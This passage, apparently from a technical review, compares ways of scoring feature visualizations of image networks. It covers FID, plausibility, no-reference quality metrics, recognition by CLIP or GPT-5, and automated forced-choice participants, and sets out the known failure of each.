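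Some of Wybitul and colleagues' images contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture of it. GPT-5 could name the concept from the words alone, and they did not count these images. A recognition score used for feature visualization would have to exclude such images or score them separately, because finding that a unit is linked to a written word is different from finding that it is linked to the concept's appearance.

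### Distance from real photographs

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, is a measure of realism. A program feeds a set of visualizations and a set of photographs to a network and records the activations in a late layer. It summarizes each set by its average activations $\mu$ and by $\Sigma$, a table of how the activations vary together. It then calculates

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big),$$

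where $v$ stands for the visualizations and $r$ for the real photographs, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. Lower is better. If the layer had only one activation, this would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose photographs of strawberries cause an average activation of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A method that always returns the same, perfectly typical strawberry has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, so its FID is 4. Another method's images are less typical, with an average of 6, but vary as much as the photographs. Their FID is 1. The second method scores better, although a single typical image might be a better explanation.

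Something similar may have happened when Görgün and colleagues varied the number of reference photographs that VITAL uses for ResNet50. Increasing the number from 5 to 50 worsened the FID from 40.3 to 58.8 but raised the share of images that CLIP recognized from 57.6% to 66.6%. Averaging over more photographs probably makes the images more typical of their class and less varied.

Fel and colleagues calculated FID with Inception v3, a separate network, using photographs of the classes being visualized. They also calculated a "plausibility" score, which is the distance from each visualization to the nearest photograph of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The table gives FID first and the plausibility score second, and lower is better for both.

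| Explained network | MACO | Olah and colleagues' method | Search over pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 231 / 1,473 | 250 / 1,815 | 247 / 1,866 |
| ViT | 242 / 1,097 | 258 / 1,817 | 269 / 1,920 |
| ResNetV2 | 313 / 1,248 | 318 / 1,837 | 346 / 1,933 |

MACO had the best scores for all three networks, though its FID for ResNetV2 was less than 2% better than that of Olah and colleagues' method. The two measures rank different methods second for FlexiViT.

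Another test on FlexiViT suggests that MACO's fixed wave magnitudes did not improve FID on their own. Without the transparency mask, noise and crops, MACO had an FID of 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of Olah and colleagues' method without its own transformations. With the transformations, MACO's FID was 208 and the older method's was 259. The transformations also lower the class scores, so researchers who judged by activation would choose different settings from those who judged by FID.

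#### Methods that match what FID measures

Fel and colleagues left generator-based methods out of their comparison because a learned prior would inevitably improve FID and plausibility scores. A generator with such a prior produces images that resemble photographs, which improves both scores whether or not the images represent the network accurately.

The same objection applies to VITAL, which has no generator but matches the activations that real photographs cause. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with this objective. They calculated the following FID values from each explained network's own activations.

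| Network | Olah and colleagues' method | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 422.4 | 360.7 | 35.8 | 58.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 59.6 | 62.6 | – | 3.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.63 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| ViT-L-16 | 990.5 | 947.0 | – | 126.3 |
| ViT-L-32 | 1,983.1 | 2,318.9 | – | 147.3 |

The values cannot be compared between rows, because networks differ in the size of their activations. Even within a row, the order can depend on which network provides the activations. Olah and colleagues' method had a better FID than MACO for ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32, but MACO was better for both networks when Görgün and colleagues used ResNet50's activations instead. DeepInversion also had a better FID than VITAL for DenseNet121, but VITAL was better with ResNet50's activations, scoring 79 to DeepInversion's 93.

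Images can have a good FID and still be hard to recognize. DeepInversion, which also uses statistics of a network's activations, produced images of DenseNet121's classes with the best FID in the table. DenseNet121 classified all of them correctly, but CLIP classified only 10% correctly. Görgün and colleagues also mapped ResNet50's activations for five breeds of dog. DeepInversion's images fell among the photographs of the right breeds, although it was hard to see a dog in the generated images.

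#### Realism and explanation

A visualization of a specific feature should not resemble an average photograph too closely. Zhou and colleagues measured this with KID, a metric related to FID, by comparing images made for one SAE feature with 2,000 unguided images from the same generator. Two sets of unguided images were 0.32 apart. As they strengthened the guidance, the feature's average activation rose from 6.2 to 10.3 and then 16.2, and the distance rose from 29.7 to 49.5 and then 64.7. Images that all show one feature must differ from a random set, so the distance would be smallest for images generated without regard to the feature.

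Comparing the images with photographs of the right class avoids this problem for output classes, but it assumes that the unit responds to the whole class in the usual way. Fel and colleagues concede that images might score worse because they reveal a network's reliance on spurious features. They also say none of their three scores is sufficient alone and recommend using them together. But FID and plausibility both measure closeness to photographs, so agreement between them adds little evidence about faithfulness.

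The MACO paper's experiment with human participants partly supports the scores, since MACO helped people more than Olah and colleagues' method did. But the scores match people's results less well across networks. The vision transformer's MACO images had a better FID than ResNetV2's, yet participants found the transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet50. The transfer score fits this result better, because other classifiers recognized fewer of the transformer's images. The comparison between networks is rough, because participants saw a different ResNet and the difficulty was averaged over all conditions, including the one without visualizations.

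### Image quality without a reference

NRQM and QualiCLIP score the quality of an image without comparing it with other images, and higher scores are better. NRQM, from 2017, predicts how people would rate the quality of a photograph that software has enlarged. QualiCLIP, from 2024, uses a version of CLIP to measure whether an image is closer to a description of a good photograph or a bad one. Zhou and colleagues used both on visualizations of 100 random SAE features, after adjusting each visualization method to reach a similar activation.

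| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.4228 | 4.4869 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.3259 | 6.7460 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.5791 | 6.7821 |

EnergyDPS scored highest on both QualiCLIP and NRQM, but MACO scored above DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP and far below it on NRQM. The order of these two methods also reversed between the scores when Zhou and colleagues tested an earlier and a later layer. The paper describes EnergyDPS's NRQM score as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, but on average it was almost equal to DiffExplainer's and well above MACO's.

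Human and AI ratings of the same images do not settle the disagreement, because the raters also differed on how to rank MACO and DiffExplainer.

The averages also hide large differences between features. For one feature, which seems to respond to wing-like patterns, MACO's images scored 8.2 on NRQM and DiffExplainer's scored 3.9. For another, MACO's scored 3.8 and DiffExplainer's 5.2.

Neither program receives any information about the unit, so if a method returned the same sharp photograph of a husky for all 100 features, both scores could be excellent. Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced EnergyDPS's generator with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, which should be poorly suited to features unrelated to faces. Yet NRQM hardly changed, falling from 6.7821 to 6.7421. QualiCLIP fell from 0.5791 to 0.4790, which was still higher than MACO's score. Zhou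 and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the images, but NRQM would not have revealed this distortion.

### A program in place of the participant

Another approach is to automate the forced-choice task that Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2023. A program that can choose between the two query photographs can also be scored by its share of correct answers.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* describes an early version. The program receives the nine photographs $r_1, \dots, r_9$ that activate the unit most and two queries, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It calculates how similar each query is to each reference and chooses the query with the closest match:

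$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \in \{x_1, x_2\}} \; \max_{i} \; \mathrm{sim}(x, r_i).$$

If the first query's best match has a similarity of 0.6 and the second's has 0.5, the program chooses the first. The network's activations determine whether this choice is correct. The researchers compared several similarity measures as substitutes for human judgement. They needed the program partly because the existing human data covered only individual neurons, and they also wanted to score other directions.

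In 2024, Zimmermann and others published a machine score that also replaces the participant with a model of how similar images look to people. Colin and colleagues report that it correlates with human results. They add that networks' scores differ mainly because of a minority of units that are very hard to interpret, which they connect with superposition.

Of the scores discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring usefulness, because the program has to predict how the network will respond to new photographs. But both programs and people can choose correctly by matching irrelevant content. If a channel responds to fences, for example, they might match the sheep that often appear near fences. A machine score could therefore agree closely with human scores and still overestimate how well the program or people identify what the channel responds to.

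Even if the early program's score equalled the human score for ResNet-50, the program and people might also have reached it in different ways. In Colin and colleagues' control experiment, people beat chance, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. The program uses only strongly activating references, so it cannot rule out a query by matching it to a weakly activating one. A better validation would also run the program with the control experiment's uninformative references and check whether it beats chance by as much as people do.

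A program validated on photographs needs a separate test before researchers use it to compare feature visualizations. The early version used only photographs, because synthetic images had repeatedly helped people less. A similarity model might match a synthetic image to a photograph by colours or textures that people ignore, or miss a match that people see. One suitable test is whether the program reproduces the advantage that photographs had over synthetic images when people saw a single reference.

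*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) provides older evidence that a program's success is a poor substitute for a person's. People and a network identified emotions in photographs of faces that showed only the pixels selected by an explanation method. The network did better than people with 6% of the pixels visible, but with more than 45% visible, people made no mistakes and the network was only about 60% accurate. The choice of explanation method also affected people's performance more clearly than the network's. The study used masked photographs rather than activation maximization, but a program used to evaluate feature visualizations could also be insensitive to useful differences between them.

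The table lists the property that each score measures and a way in which it has failed or could fail.

| Score | What it measures | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Activation reached | Activation | Images with very different content can activate a unit equally strongly |
| Accuracy of the explained network | Activation relative to other classes | Unrecognizable images can reach 100% |
| Accuracy of a second network | Recognizability to similar networks | Both networks may rely on the same misleading cue |
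| Recognition by CLIP or GPT-5 | Recognizability to an AI model | People may not recognize the image, or it may contain a written word |
| FID and plausibility | Realism | Methods that imitate photographs have an advantage, and the order can depend on the network used |
| NRQM and QualiCLIP | Visual quality, an aspect of realism | Neither takes the unit into account, and they can rank methods in opposite orders |
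| Machine participant | Usefulness for predicting strong activation | It can match irrelevant content, and the human scores it imitates include answers found by elimination |
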